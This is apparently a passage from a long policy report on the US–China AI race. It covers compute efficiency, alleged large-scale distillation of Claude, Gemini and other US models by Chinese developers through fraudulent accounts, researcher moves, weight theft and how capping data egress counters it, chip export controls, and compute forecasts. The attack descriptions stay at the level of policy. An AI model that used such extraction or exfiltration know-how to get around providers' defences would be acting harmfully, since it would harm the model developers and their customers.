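Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Epoch's 2024 study measured how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text, so it mostly missed the later gains from post-training. Scher used benchmark scores from 2023 to 2025, which include those gains and also any training towards the tests. For each level of capability, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with record low compute. This measures the most efficient followers, who are the right group for this question, though their results look better than those of followers in general. He also counted only the compute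 that a developer used for its own training. If the developer trained on a stronger model's answers, the compute behind those answers is missing, and some of the 60-fold gain comes from distillation. Scher warned that his analysis was quick and might contain major mistakes.

The threefold figure is hard to reconcile with a Chinese lag of about six months unless Chinese developers can put more than half as much compute into a comparable model as their US rivals did. The right figure for catching up is probably between the two estimates, as is the figure from comparing V3 with GPT-4.

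### What distillation transfers

In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model to imitate a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. The weaker model gains most when the answers include worked reasoning, because it then learns an approach as well as a conclusion. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, which is uncontroversial.

The R1 paper reports that a small model did far better when it copied a stronger model than when it learned independently. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba in two ways. With reinforcement learning alone, the model solved 47% of the problems from a difficult American mathematics competition. When trained on examples written by R1, it solved about 73%, compared with about 80% for R1 itself.

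### The accusations and the replies

OpenAI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek might have used its data without permission. The accusations became much more specific in 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese developers using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for only 150,000. In June, Anthropic told two US senators that Alibaba had run a larger campaign, with 28.8 million exchanges in six weeks. Other US companies reported attacks too. Google described one involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

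Anthropic later reported higher figures. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, 23 million to Moonshot over the same months, 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July and 3.4 million to Z.ai. These totals need some care because Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of sending their customers' questions to Claude and presenting the answers as their own (The Free Press Journal, *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*). A developer can train on such exchanges, but they may teach a model less than the same number of questions written for training, because customers chose the questions.

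On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies wrote that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They thought the Chinese government probably knew about it. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies presented no direct evidence that the state directed it.

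The agencies also called the $5.6 million figure misleading because it excludes the cost of distilled data. This argument looks weak. Most of the models they accuse DeepSeek of copying, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out months after V3 and R1. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions released under the same names, but not for the model that cost $5.6 million. Only some variants of GPT-4 are old enough. The data would also have been cheap. Anthropic charged $15 per million tokens of output from its mid-sized models in 2025, so ten billion tokens would have cost $150,000. Distillation mainly saves a follower the cost of research and development, and the $5.6 million never included DeepSeek's own research either.

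Chinese replies mostly rejected the premise. The Chinese embassy called an earlier White House accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In June, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that distillation was widely adopted and that the accusations came from "technological hegemony anxiety". Anthropic later accused SenseTime as well. DeepSeek gave a more specific answer in 2025, when *Nature* published the R1 paper. It told reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though V3's training text came from the web and may have contained some of their output. That denial covers only one company's models and one kind of example.

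### How much of the catch-up distillation explains

Nobody has published a measurement of how much distillation contributes to Chinese models. Anthropic attributes Chinese advances "in significant part" to copied capabilities, but it has a commercial and political interest in the answer. The size of the alleged campaigns gives a rough idea of what is possible. DeepSeek used about 1.5 million examples in the main fine-tuning stage for V3 and about 800,000 for R1. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek are few by comparison, but the 13 million attributed to MiniMax are many times larger than either dataset. Pre-training requires far more data. Even at 5,000 tokens each, 13 million exchanges would total 65 billion tokens, less than half a percent of V3's pre-training data. Distillation could therefore supply much of the data for post-training, where a model learns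 to reason, write code and use tools, but the developer still has to build a strong base model.

US agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, which came out only weeks before K3. A few weeks is enough time to improve a nearly finished model, but not to pre-train one of K3's size.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is harder to explain mainly by distillation. Anthropic likened its hacking ability to that of the restricted Mythos Preview. Anthropic also says that Z.ai tried to extract cyber skills from Fable, Anthropic's strongest public model, but gave up because the defences were too good. Z.ai then turned to the older Opus 4.6. If both claims are right, Z.ai approached Mythos Preview's hacking ability in about five months, mostly by means other than distillation.

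*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) offers a simple model of closing one of several routes to a capability. Each route has a constant chance per month of delivering the capability, independently of the others, so the rates add up and the average wait is one divided by their sum. A follower who waits six months on average has a total rate of two per year. If distillation supplies a quarter of that rate, stopping it completely lengthens the average wait to eight months, and if it supplies half, to a year. Anthropic believes that ending both distillation and China's evasive access to chips could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In this example, those two routes would need to supply between half and three quarters of the total rate to produce that lead, which is possible but unproven. The model probably overstates the gain from closing a route, because a blocked developer would put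 more effort into the others.

Stopping distillation would be hard. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. US export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation in June 2026, according to *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The September advisory recommends that companies improve detection, share more information with each other and give suspected copiers subtly worse answers. The last measure could harm honest customers who use a model heavily.

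Anthropic also argues that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, so export controls limit it too. Training the underlying model does require them, but it is less clear that distillation does. Post-training, where the copying happens, took under 0.2% of DeepSeek-V3's chip-hours, although developers have since put far more compute into that stage.

### Researchers and stolen secrets

Researchers know things that rarely appear in papers, such as which experiments failed or how to keep a training run stable across thousands of chips, and a single hire can transfer this knowledge within weeks. In 2025 Wu Yonghui left Google for ByteDance and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent, both for senior AI posts. But China no longer depends on returnees. A Hoover Institution study of about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers found that more than half had never left China to study or work,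 and only about a quarter had ever been affiliated with a US institution. US policy has limited influence over the transfer of knowledge through hiring, and making Chinese researchers unwelcome in America would probably speed it up.

Theft can transfer the same kind of knowledge without anyone changing jobs. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files on the company's AI chips and computing systems while he was involved with Chinese start-ups. Stealing a model's weights would be a bigger gain, because the thief would get the whole model at once instead of an imitation. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, which an ordinary one-gigabit connection could carry in about six hours. A 2024 RAND study listed 38 ways to attack a company's weights. One countermeasure is to cap how much data can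 leave the servers, which stretches the transfer from hours to months and gives defenders time to notice it.

Stolen model weights become outdated when the next model comes out, and they don't include the method for making that model. Stolen training methods stay useful for longer, but applying them requires skilled people and enough chips.

### Whether a follower can overtake

Many people argue that copying can help a developer narrow the gap but not take the lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April 2026 that foreign developers who distil US models do not reproduce their full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). DeepSeek's experiment with R1 and the smaller model also supports this view. Copying also helps less as the follower gets closer, because there is less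 left to copy.

This argument about imitation is sound, but it is a poor basis for predicting that China will stay behind. A developer can learn from several teacher models and then add its own reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Moonshot allegedly drew on 18 US models, and its Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on most of Moonshot's own benchmarks, though not on ExploitBench. A company can also use the money and chips it saves by copying for original work. Stolen weights would let China reach parity directly, after which the country with more compute or better ideas could pull ahead.

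Some evidence suggests that the chip shortage made Chinese developers more inventive. DeepSeek worked around the H800's slow connections by reserving 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication, which it would have had less reason to do with better hardware. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese research shifted towards methods that save compute after the 2022 controls, relative to research in other countries. Chinese developers also made more copies of open-source AI projects to work on around major US policy announcements. The average increase was 0.143 copies per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American developers.

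Those are associations, and some of the change might have happened without the October 2022 controls, because ChatGPT appeared less than two months later and set off a worldwide rush into language models. A shift towards efficiency also doesn't necessarily mean more invention overall. Researchers with more chips can run more experiments, and Anthropic reasonably argues that this produces better algorithms too. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. The shortage probably affected what Chinese developers invented more than how much they invented. Because DeepSeek published its methods, American companies could apply them on far larger fleets of chips.

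### If US laboratories become more secretive

Distillation is the channel US companies could restrict most. They could hide more of their models' reasoning, check customers' identities or sell only weaker versions of their models. These restrictions would reduce the revenue that funds the next model, so companies are unlikely to go very far while AI is mainly a business. That could change if the best models became more valuable for AI research inside the company than as products. Chinese developers would then lose access to the best models to distill from just when US progress was fastest.

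Better security would make theft harder, and stricter publication rules would slow the spread of new methods, though the leading US companies have already stopped publishing most of theirs. Neither measure would affect exchanges among Chinese developers or the training of researchers in China, and neither would prevent independent rediscovery, which gets easier as computing becomes cheaper and more people work on the same problems.

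A longer timeline also reduces the value of any particular secret. An idea that a US company keeps secret throughout 2026 might be decisive if AGI arrives in 2027. By 2032, Chinese developers would almost certainly have found it, bought it, stolen it or replaced it with something better. The lag would then depend on what US companies had discovered in the previous year or so and how well they had kept it secret.

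## How export controls work, and how they have weakened and tightened

An idea that leaks from a US company can reach every Chinese developer within months. Advanced chips are harder to spread because they are physical objects that only a few companies can make, so since 2022 the US government has focused mainly on controlling hardware.

### What the rules cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the export rules, decides on licences and investigates violations. The Justice Department prosecutes criminal cases. When BIS reviews applications under a "presumption of denial", it refuses nearly all of them, while "case-by-case" review has no presumption either way. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence even for many goods that others can buy without one.

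The controls act at several points between the chip factory and the person using the chip:

| What BIS controls | Where the control acts | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Chinese factories that want to make advanced chips | October 2022, widened in 2023 and 2024 |
| Software for designing and making chips | Design companies and factories | 2022 and 2024 |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Assembly of AI chips | December 2024 |
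| Contract manufacturing | Foreign factories taking orders from chip designers | January 2025, tightened in November 2026 |
| Finished AI chips and servers | Sale to the buyer | October 2022, revised in 2023 and 2026 |
| Remote access | Data centres renting out chips | November 2026 |

Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan. BIS controls them through the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority over items made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. According to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, BIS extended this authority in December 2024 to foreign chipmaking machines that contained any US-origin chip, and told exporters to presume that every machine contained one.

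The first controls, issued on 7 October 2022, also barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. The United States acted alone at first, and Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the chipmaking equipment, added restrictions later. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production* quotes an earlier speech in which Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, explained the reasoning. The old policy was a "sliding scale" that kept the United States a couple of generations ahead, but Sullivan wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips.

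### Chips built to fit under the limits

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it was fast at both calculating and exchanging data with other chips. The H800, on which DeepSeek trained V3, escaped the rule because it exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 BIS closed this loophole by dropping the data-exchange test. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* describes the replacement, which uses two measures.

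Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it runs twice as fast, which gives the same TPP. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. BIS added it to stop buyers from combining many small chips, each under the TPP limit.

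Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, regardless of its density. The H800 calculated as fast as the H100, so its TPP was more than three times that threshold. BIS also restricted less powerful chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, came in just under these limits, with a TPP of about 2,370 against a limit of 2,400 and a density of about 2.9 against a limit of 3.2. It has only 15% of the H100's TPP, so it is poor for training. But BIS did not limit its memory, which delivers data faster than the H100's. That makes the H20 more useful for running trained models, which often depends more on memory than on calculation.

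The Trump administration required a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and reversed itself in July. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from the company's AI chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. The Commerce Department also stopped the leading suppliers of chip design software from selling to China in May and let them resume in July, during trade talks.

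### From wider controls to the H200

Before Trump took office, the Biden administration had been broadening the controls. On 2 December 2024 it extended them to HBM and more equipment, and added over 140 names to the Entity List. In January 2025 BIS tightened the rules for contract manufacturers, after chips that Taiwan's TSMC had made for another customer were found in Huawei's AI processors. Manufacturers now had to presume that an advanced chip was a restricted AI chip unless they could show otherwise.

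The same month, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, sorted countries into tiers and controlled the weights of some leading models. The rule aimed to stop China from getting chips through third countries, but it also rationed chips to countries friendly to the United States. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

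The largest loosening followed Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in the autumn of 2025. In December, Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial for it and similar chips with case-by-case review. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, with more and faster memory. The most powerful chip that China could legally buy therefore had almost seven times the TPP of the H20.

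Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions for exporting H200 chips to China. Exports could not exceed half the quantity shipped to US customers for domestic use, or take factory capacity away from those customers. Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Bringing the chips into the country for testing also let the US government charge a 25% tariff on them.

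The export volumes are confusing because approvals, shipments and deliveries differ so much. BIS approved exports of 879,868 advanced AI chips, including AMD's as well as Nvidia's, to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional records described by the tabloid RadarOnline in *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). Yet in July 2026 the US government still officially described H200 exports as "minimal". Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion of sales to China from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, for the quarter ending on 25 October.

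Most of the chips seem to have stopped in Hong Kong. About 600,000 H200s were waiting there in November because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, and several big Chinese internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. At an assumed $25,000 a chip, that many would cost $15 billion, while $2.4 billion would buy 96,000. Either Nvidia booked most of those sales in another period, or the reported figure for the stock is too high.

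Nvidia announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China. The halt does not affect those already in Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China. If the figure of 600,000 is right, Beijing could let nearly 300 times as many chips into the mainland as DeepSeek used to train V3. So far Beijing has done more than Washington to keep H200s out of mainland China, because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. It could reverse that policy much faster than anyone could build a chip factory.

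Those Chinese chips also weaken the controls, because US licensing rules cannot stop Alibaba from buying processors from Huawei. The US restricts China's access to chipmaking equipment, memory and contract manufacturing largely to keep such substitutes scarce.

### Smuggling

Smugglers typically buy chips through a company in a country where sales are legal, then send them to China under false papers. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China this way in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because investigators see only the shipments they catch and the chips sellers advertise.

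Even the middle estimate is much smaller than the number of chips BIS approved between December 2025 and May 2026. But smugglers can supply Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which no Chinese company can buy legally, so the two totals are not directly comparable.

The most prominent suspected case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. It made deals with Nvidia reportedly worth $12 billion, and US officials suspect that it diverted some of the chips to China. According to the official chronology in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list, and US agents inspected the company's sites with Singaporean police. The Justice Department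 then took over the criminal inquiry. In November 2026 the investigation was still open, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was complaining that Commerce had been late to restrict sales to the company.

The allegations remain unproven, but the case shows two weaknesses in enforcement. A company that legally rents chips to Chinese customers has a good reason to own many of them, so a big order does not look suspicious. And the seller took the first known step to cut off the company's supply, more than a year before the government tightened its own rules. The Singaporean government has also investigated possible false declarations about servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia. US inspectors need that kind of help from foreign police, but they will not get it everywhere.

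### Renting chips abroad

Before November 2026, US rules restricted the shipment of chips to Chinese companies, but these companies could use chips without smuggling them by renting capacity in foreign data centres, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. Many customers may have assumed they had more freedom to do this than they did. BIS now says that an existing control already applied if a Chinese company bought the capacity or used more than half of it remotely, though a company could still rent a large minority share.

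Nobody has published a good count of the rented chips. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new restrictions might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*. That would be 10–13% of Nvidia's total revenue at its latest quarterly rate, and about five or six times its legal Hopper sales to China. The forecast covers all sales the new rule might disrupt, including those to other customers in Southeast Asia, so it probably overstates the Chinese share. Still, it suggests that renting was becoming a much bigger source of computing power for China than direct purchases.

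### The rule of November 2026

BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it applies before the public has commented on it. The rule is the first broad attempt to control who uses an advanced chip after a legal sale, wherever the chip is.

Under the central provision, a supplier needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre gives or will give a Chinese company access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters are in China, so a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba is covered. The same rules apply to companies from Macau and from countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

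The limit of 12,000,000 TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s, which have a TPP of about 15,800 each. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* gives a similar figure of about 750. For Blackwell chips, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each, the limit is only about 330 chips, so four of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks stay under it and a fifth exceeds it.

A cluster of 760 H100s is small by frontier standards, but it could complete DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million chip-hours of training in about five months, assuming it ran as efficiently. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough chips in one place to train a model comparable to those of late 2024, but not a 2026 frontier model.

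The limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked" centres, which the National Law Review describes as sites that share computing resources or workloads. Renting 700 chips at each of ten sites would not necessarily avoid the limit, because a training run spread across the sites would link them. A company might rent many small clusters to run a finished model for customers, which is easier to divide because separate copies can answer separate questions.

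BIS also tried to stop suppliers from ignoring signs of prohibited use. A supplier has to find out how a data centre checks its customers' ownership, and if the centre refuses to say, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers a non-Chinese intermediary that trains a model for a Chinese company. Obligations also continue after the sale, so if a data centre buys chips for European customers and later gives a Chinese company more than the limit, the change requires authorisation.

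A second provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. About 40 countries already had this requirement, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). BIS waives the requirement for the five new countries if the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States and the exporter reports each month's shipments. An American cloud company can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia, but it still needs a licence to give a Chinese customer more than 12,000,000 TPP.

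The rule also exempts computing used only for recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos on a social media site, but not systems that generate text, images, video or software. The exemption matters to companies like ByteDance, but its terms are unclear. Katten points out that the rule's introduction seems to contradict the exemption by requiring a licence for such data centres after 90 days.

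Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit got 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS will judge applications case by case and has not said what would persuade it to grant one, or what happens to applications still pending at the deadline. A lenient official could therefore undo much of the rule by granting licences, without changing its text.

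The rule removes two ways for contract manufacturers to show that an advanced chip is not a restricted AI chip when the chip's designer is in China or certain other countries, or belongs to a company from one of them. It also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. Washington rejected a worldwide licensing system in 2025, then adopted a worldwide condition on use 18 months later.

The new rule applies to exports and transfers abroad, so it probably does not cover chips that stay in the United States. A bill from Representative Michael Lawler, which has passed the House, would extend export control law to remote access.

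### Divisions in Washington

BIS said the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual description of a Commerce Department regulation. Treasury Secretary Bessent had just accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's department of acting too late on Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing and said he understood both sides.

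Trump wants to keep the best chips from China for only a limited time. In an interview from Shenzhen, where he met Xi that week, he said that Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in "two years or three years", when Americans would have something better, according to The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*. A two-year wait would end in his last months in office, and a three-year wait would end under his successor. Selling chips to China once Americans have better ones amounts to the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected in 2022.

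Congress wants to limit the president's control over chip exports. In early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review licences for advanced AI chips, and its sponsors want to keep Blackwell chips out of China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would make it possible to track where exported chips go. The Match Act would press the Netherlands and Japan to match US limits on chipmaking equipment.

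None of the three had become law by then, though Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had removed a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, at the same stage. Nvidia's influence has since fallen. Huang resigned as chief executive in November over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. He returned 11 days later with Trump's help. Democrats also won both houses of Congress that month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Many of them have promised to investigate Nvidia and chip exports.

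An 18-month ban on Blackwell sales enacted in December 2026 would expire in mid-2028, a few months before the earlier of Trump's two dates. So it would stop him from bringing the sale forward in a trade deal, but not from making the sale he described.

### China's leverage in minerals

China's Commerce Ministry said that the November rule violated understandings between Trump and Xi, and it threatened countermeasures without naming any. Its strongest known option is to restrict minerals. In December 2024, just after the controls on HBM, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors, satellites and weapons. China restricted seven rare earth elements in April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, and added more in October.

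These measures helped push Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea that autumn, China suspended the mineral ban for a year.

On 24 November 2026, eight days after BIS released its rule, China extended the suspension of its ban on exporting critical minerals by only two months, to 27 January 2027. The wider trade truce expires on 10 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that even during the suspension, Chinese exporters need licences for these minerals and may not supply the US military (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). Beijing can therefore slow deliveries without formally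 ending the truce.

The Straits Times reports in *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) that Beijing is waiting for now to see how strictly Washington enforces the new rule. Retaliation has drawbacks for China too, because it would endanger the tariff relief and could strengthen the Americans who want tighter controls. It also gives other countries a reason to open mines and refineries, just as the chip controls encourage China to build its own chip industry. Over five or more years, the new mines and refineries could weaken China's hold on some minerals.

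### How long a rule lasts

US export controls weakened from the middle of 2025 to the summer of 2026, as Washington allowed the H20 again, abandoned the Diffusion Rule and opened the way for the H200. They began to tighten in the autumn. The November rule restricts what was probably a larger source of computing power than direct sales, and bills in Congress would tighten the controls further. Nvidia has also stopped shipping the H200. But the January 2026 policy on the H200 is still in force, so Washington officially remains willing to sell Chinese companies some of the same chips that it now restricts them from using in Malaysia.

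Individual rules have not lasted long. The limits that allowed the H800 were in place for a year. Those that allowed the H20 lasted about a year and a half, and the ban on it lasted three months. BIS kept the H200 under a presumption of denial until January 2026, when the chip was about two years old. Each of these changes was an executive decision, and the next president could make more without asking Congress. An act of Congress would last longer, but its effect would still depend on how officials granted licences and how many inspectors they sent.

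Two of the controls have been much steadier than the rest. Neither Biden nor Trump has allowed Nvidia to sell China its best current chips, and neither has reopened general sales of the most advanced chipmaking equipment. Both parties in Congress support these restrictions, so they are the most likely to survive a change of president in 2029.

If AGI arrives in 2027, companies have already bought or ordered most of the chips that matter, and the November rule could make a real difference to what China can use. By 2032, there will have been at least one more president and several more generations of chips. A limit of 12,000,000 TPP will cover far fewer chips than it does today, and someone will have to decide whether to raise it. If Trump's successor follows the timetable Trump suggested, Chinese companies will have been buying Blackwell chips legally for about three years, and the chips worth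 restricting will be ones Nvidia has not yet designed.

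## How the balance of computing power could change by the early 2030s

A later AGI date would give China more time to build a chip industry, but also give the United States more time to add to its stock of chips. In 2025 the AI Futures Project argued in detail that compute would keep the United States ahead, but conceded that this argument depended on AGI coming soon.

### The argument of *Why America Wins*

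In *Why America Wins* (2025), the AI Futures Project answered readers who thought its scenario underrated China. It estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15% and all other countries 10%. It expected those shares to stay about the same through 2027, even if smuggling continued and Chinese factories expanded.

However, no single company has all of a country's chips. The group estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. In the scenario, China starts pooling its chips in 2026 and gives one national project 10% of the world total, or two-thirds of its own chips. US chips stay divided among companies, but the leading American company has 15–20% of the world total. That is one and a half to two times as much compute as the Chinese project has, and the group forecast that China would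 lag by three to six months.

The group did not think Chinese talent could make up the difference. In its model of an intelligence explosion, AI systems enlarge the research workforce a thousandfold, with every new worker as good as the best humans, yet progress speeds up only 25-fold because researchers run out of compute for experiments. If that is roughly right, having two to four times as many human researchers would help China very little. But the 25-fold figure comes from modelling an extreme case, and DeepSeek's record suggests that good researchers can achieve a lot with limited hardware.

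In its discussion of Chinese chipmaking, the group wrote that if the intelligence explosion doesn't happen until the 2030s, "then we agree China will be in ...". If controls were weakly enforced, it expected the United States to have a slight lead in 2027 and almost none by 2030. With strict enforcement, it thought a strong lead could last to 2035 and beyond.

Barath Harithas reached nearly the opposite conclusion about timing in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He agreed that the chips available to the best-equipped developer matter more than national totals. In the near term, he argued, China can assemble a cluster as large as the leading American ones from smuggled chips, weakened Nvidia chips and Huawei processors. But if a frontier model in 2030 needs millions of chips, that mix will no longer be enough.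 So a later arrival of AGI helps China only if its chip supply grows faster than the compute a frontier model needs.

### China's share today

The estimates for 2024 matched *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of 500 AI supercomputers that put the United States at about 75% of total performance and China at 15%. Epoch AI's more recent *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records, reports that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The two estimates count different things, so the difference between 15% and 10% doesn't prove that China lost ground.

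*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports two estimates of China's total compute, both about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. This unit converts every chip into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same calculating speed. One author worked from the supply of chips and the other from the compute that Chinese models seem to need. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the demand-side estimate depends on an assumed rate of use. It finds a minimum of 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumes that China uses only 20% of its fleet at any time. At 40%, the same method would give 1.4 million.

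Epoch AI's middle estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents was roughly a third of China's compute, which implies that China had about 2 million in total at the end of 2025. Stanford HAI put the world total at 17.1 million, so a Chinese total of 2 to 2.8 million would be 12–16% of it, if the dates are close enough to compare. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures for verified Chinese systems as lower bounds because China publishes so little about its data centres.

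These estimates cover only the chips inside China. Chinese companies also rent American chips abroad, and King (2026) calculated that this could be adding more than 60% to China's AI compute (*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*). If the chips inside China made up 10% of the world's compute, rented chips would bring China's total to about 16%, at least until the November 2026 rule takes full effect.

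Forecasts for around 2030 show the US–China compute gap narrowing only slowly. According to the *Compute Forecast* from Europe 2031, a scenario about Europe's place in AI, the AI Futures Project now assumes that the United States has 87% of AI compute and China 11% in 2026, moving to 84% and 16% by the end of the decade. Europe 2031 itself expects a similar Chinese share, around 15% by 2031, but a much larger share for other countries. *Why America Wins* described a near-zero American lead in 2030 as possible under weak enforcement, but neither forecast is close to that.

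### Converting a compute ratio into months

Simple arithmetic, which does not come from any of these forecasters, connects a shortage of compute to a lag in time. Suppose the leading project's compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, and a rival always has 1/*k* as much. The rival reaches the leader's present level after *t* years, when *g*ᵗ = *k*, so

*t* = ln *k* / ln *g*.

| Yearly growth (*g*) | Leader has 1.5 times as much | Twice as much | 3 times | 5 times |
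|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 3 months | 5 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| 2.5-fold | 5 months | 9 months | 14 months | 21 months |
| 2-fold | 7 months | 12 months | 19 months | 28 months |

If computing power grows fivefold a year, the AI Futures Project's ratios of 1.5 and 2 translate into gaps of about three and five months, close to its own forecast. Epoch AI found that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown at roughly that rate since 2020. But the world's supply of chips is growing more slowly. Epoch AI calculates that the computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

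The leading companies can outgrow the market only by taking a larger share of it. A company with 15% of the world's compute that doubled its share every year would have all of it in less than three years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* makes a similar point, that once the top developers have captured much of the total, their growth will depend on chip production. By the early 2030s *g* is therefore more likely to be 2 or 2.5 than 5. The same ratio of compute would then mean a longer lag in months, even though China would be no further behind in compute, because both countries would take longer to grow their compute by that ratio.

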